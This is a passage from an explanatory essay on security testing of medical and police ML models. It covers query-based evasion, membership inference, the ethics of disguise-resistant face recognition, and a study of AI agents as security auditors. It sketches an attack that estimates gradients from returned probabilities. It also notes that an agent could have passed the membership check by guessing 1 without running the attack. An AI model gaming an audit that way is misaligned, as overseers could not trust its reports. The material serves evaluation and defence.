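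Retraining invalidates earlier test results for evasion, backdoors and membership inference, so buyers need to know when it happens. A supplier can provide a hash of the tested model file, and the hospital or police force can compare it with the hash of the file it is running. A newly published attack is also a reason to retest, even if the model has not changed.

### What outsiders receive

The assumed access in these plans depends partly on choices by the supplier. Suppose an X-ray tool returns full probabilities. An attacker who wants to know whether a small change v to image x helps him can submit both versions and estimate

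effect of v ≈ [s(x + hv) − s(x)] / h

where s is the tool's probability of pneumonia and h is the size of the step. If the probability falls from 0.8304 to 0.8300, he knows he is moving in the right direction. A tool that rounds to whole percentages would return 83 per cent both times, and he would need larger steps or more queries. A tool that returns only a flag would tell him nothing until the image crossed the threshold.

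Hiding the probabilities slows attacks but does not stop them. Cao and colleagues searched for their colours using only the liveness detector's yes-or-no answers, and in simulation fooled it more than 90 per cent of the time within 100 queries. Wang and colleagues describe a membership attack that also needs only labels. The attacker submits slightly shifted copies of a picture and uses the pattern of correct and incorrect answers to infer whether the network was trained on that picture. According to Chang and colleagues, heat maps that explain a diagnosis can also help attackers, so a supplier should count them as part of the output.

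Releasing the model's weights, or parameters, changes much more. A clinician who submits 20 images a day would need 50 working days for an attack that requires 1,000 answers, and the hospital could see her queries in its logs. With the weights on her own computer, she could finish the same day without the hospital seeing her queries, and she could calculate the best change to an image directly. The supplier could not limit her attempts, and it could not withdraw the model once copies had spread.

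Releasing a model also lets independent researchers look for backdoors and measure leaks without the supplier's permission. Before publishing a medical model, a supplier should run the white-box and membership tests and judge the membership result by the most exposed patients, because it cannot protect them after release.

For a street camera, the match score usually stays inside the police system. But if the supplier sells the same network in a door lock or phone app, a wanted person may be able to practise attacks on that product, so the plan gives testers a copy of it.

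### Should a surveillance system resist evasion?

A hospital classifier that is harder to fool benefits almost everyone except the attacker. In surveillance, greater robustness also makes it harder for ordinary people to avoid recognition, and some critics think nobody should build these systems.

The police case for software that resists evasion starts from the purpose of live facial recognition, which the College of Policing's *Police use of live facial recognition technology* describes as finding suspects, people wanted by the courts and vulnerable people such as those who are missing. If wearing a scarf prevents recognition, the people with most reason to hide will escape while the system still scans everyone else. Passers-by would lose the same amount of privacy for less public benefit. On this view, a force that may lawfully search a crowd for a violent offender should use software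 that can find him, because leaving a known weakness in place mainly protects people who prepare to evade the system.

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue against making face recognition better at identifying people in disguise. The people a system watches often cannot opt out or vote on its use, and disguise may be their only way to refuse. The software cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so any improvement that exposes one also exposes the other. They also describe an arms race in which protesters try masks, then patterned clothing and glasses, until the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. They admit the scenario may seem far-fetched, but it illustrates a real risk that each defence leads to a more intrusive one.

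Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37*, people at peaceful assemblies may wear masks to protect their privacy, including from new surveillance technology, and a disguise does not by itself imply violent intent. States should allow this anonymity unless someone's conduct gives reasonable grounds for arrest or there is a similarly compelling reason. Face recognition software searching a crowd for a masked man wanted for robbery has to analyse every masked face, so it removes the anonymity of people to whom no exception applies, even if the police could argue that one applies to him. The guidance concerns assemblies and does not settle what police may do on an ordinary shopping street.

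It also matters who is on the list, because the argument about violent offenders does not justify overcoming a witness's disguise. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition guidelines are good, a new UK guide is not* reported in 2022 that police forces could consider adding victims, possible witnesses and close associates of people already listed.

Measuring evasion and preventing it are separate decisions, and the case for measuring is much stronger. A court cannot weigh the benefit of scanning 100,000 people without knowing how many wanted people could avoid detection by wearing a scarf, and critics could use a poor result to argue that the benefit is too small. A police force can publish the overall evasion rate without naming the disguises that work best. Supporters and critics of the surveillance should both accept some protections, such as securing face templates and preventing disguises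 from triggering false alerts for other people, because these do not stop anyone from hiding.

Whether to train the software to recognise masked faces is a political choice. Albert and colleagues want vendors to refuse such work where civil liberties are at risk, but they concede that voluntary rules have had limited success in restraining the spyware industry. Legislators would be better placed to decide, and could forbid the use of such software at protests. That ban would protect protesters only if someone enforced it, because a network trained to recognise masked faces can do so wherever it is deployed.

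### AI agents as auditors

Repeating these tests after every retraining would take specialist staff that many hospitals lack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, July 2026) examined whether AI agents, language models that can write and run programs, could do some of the work. Each agent received a trained medical model, patient data and written instructions. It had to measure the model's resistance to small changes in the input, its resistance to membership inference, how well its predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes, and how far patients' records lay from the point where the prediction flipped. It then had to combine these four results into a score out of 100.

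Three agents each attempted six versions of the task three times, for a total of 54 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs with results close to the reference answers. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 11. Of its seven failed runs, five ended without a report, one produced an empty file, and one had the right measurements but the wrong total. The runs cost about $47 altogether, and Claude could complete the six versions in roughly 25 minutes.

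This is good evidence that agents can carry out a fixed test cheaply, but it does not show that they can work out how to attack a hospital's classifier, because the instructions outlined every attack. The study used no images or neural networks. Its models predicted breast cancer from 30 cell measurements, or death in intensive care from eight basic facts such as heart rate and age. The study also did not test for poisoning. Its scoring formula comes from Eniolade's own earlier preprint, which nobody has independently reviewed.

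The membership part is especially weak. The reference scores for all six models lay between 0.965 and 1, and the marking accepted any answer within 0.10. An agent that answered 1 every time without running the attack would have passed, and the study kept no record of the agents' commands. The other three measurements varied too much between models for a single repeated guess to pass every time. The membership score also reflects only the attack's average accuracy, not the risk to the most exposed patients.

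A combined score can also hide a complete failure. A model with no resistance to small changes but perfect marks elsewhere would score 65, enough for a "conditional" rating instead of "not recommended". Two of the models got full marks for resisting small changes, but Eniolade acknowledges that the attack may have been unsuited to them. The audit did not include an adaptive attack, which could have settled the question.

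Breaking an unfamiliar defence is harder than following instructions. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best combination of agents broke 87 per cent of image-classifier defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but 37 per cent of those in researchers' original code. Those agents date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A hospital could reasonably have specialists design the attacks and let an agent rerun established tests after each update, planting faults to check that the agent notices them. The hospital would also have to control where the agent sends data, because the audit gives the agent access to patients' records.
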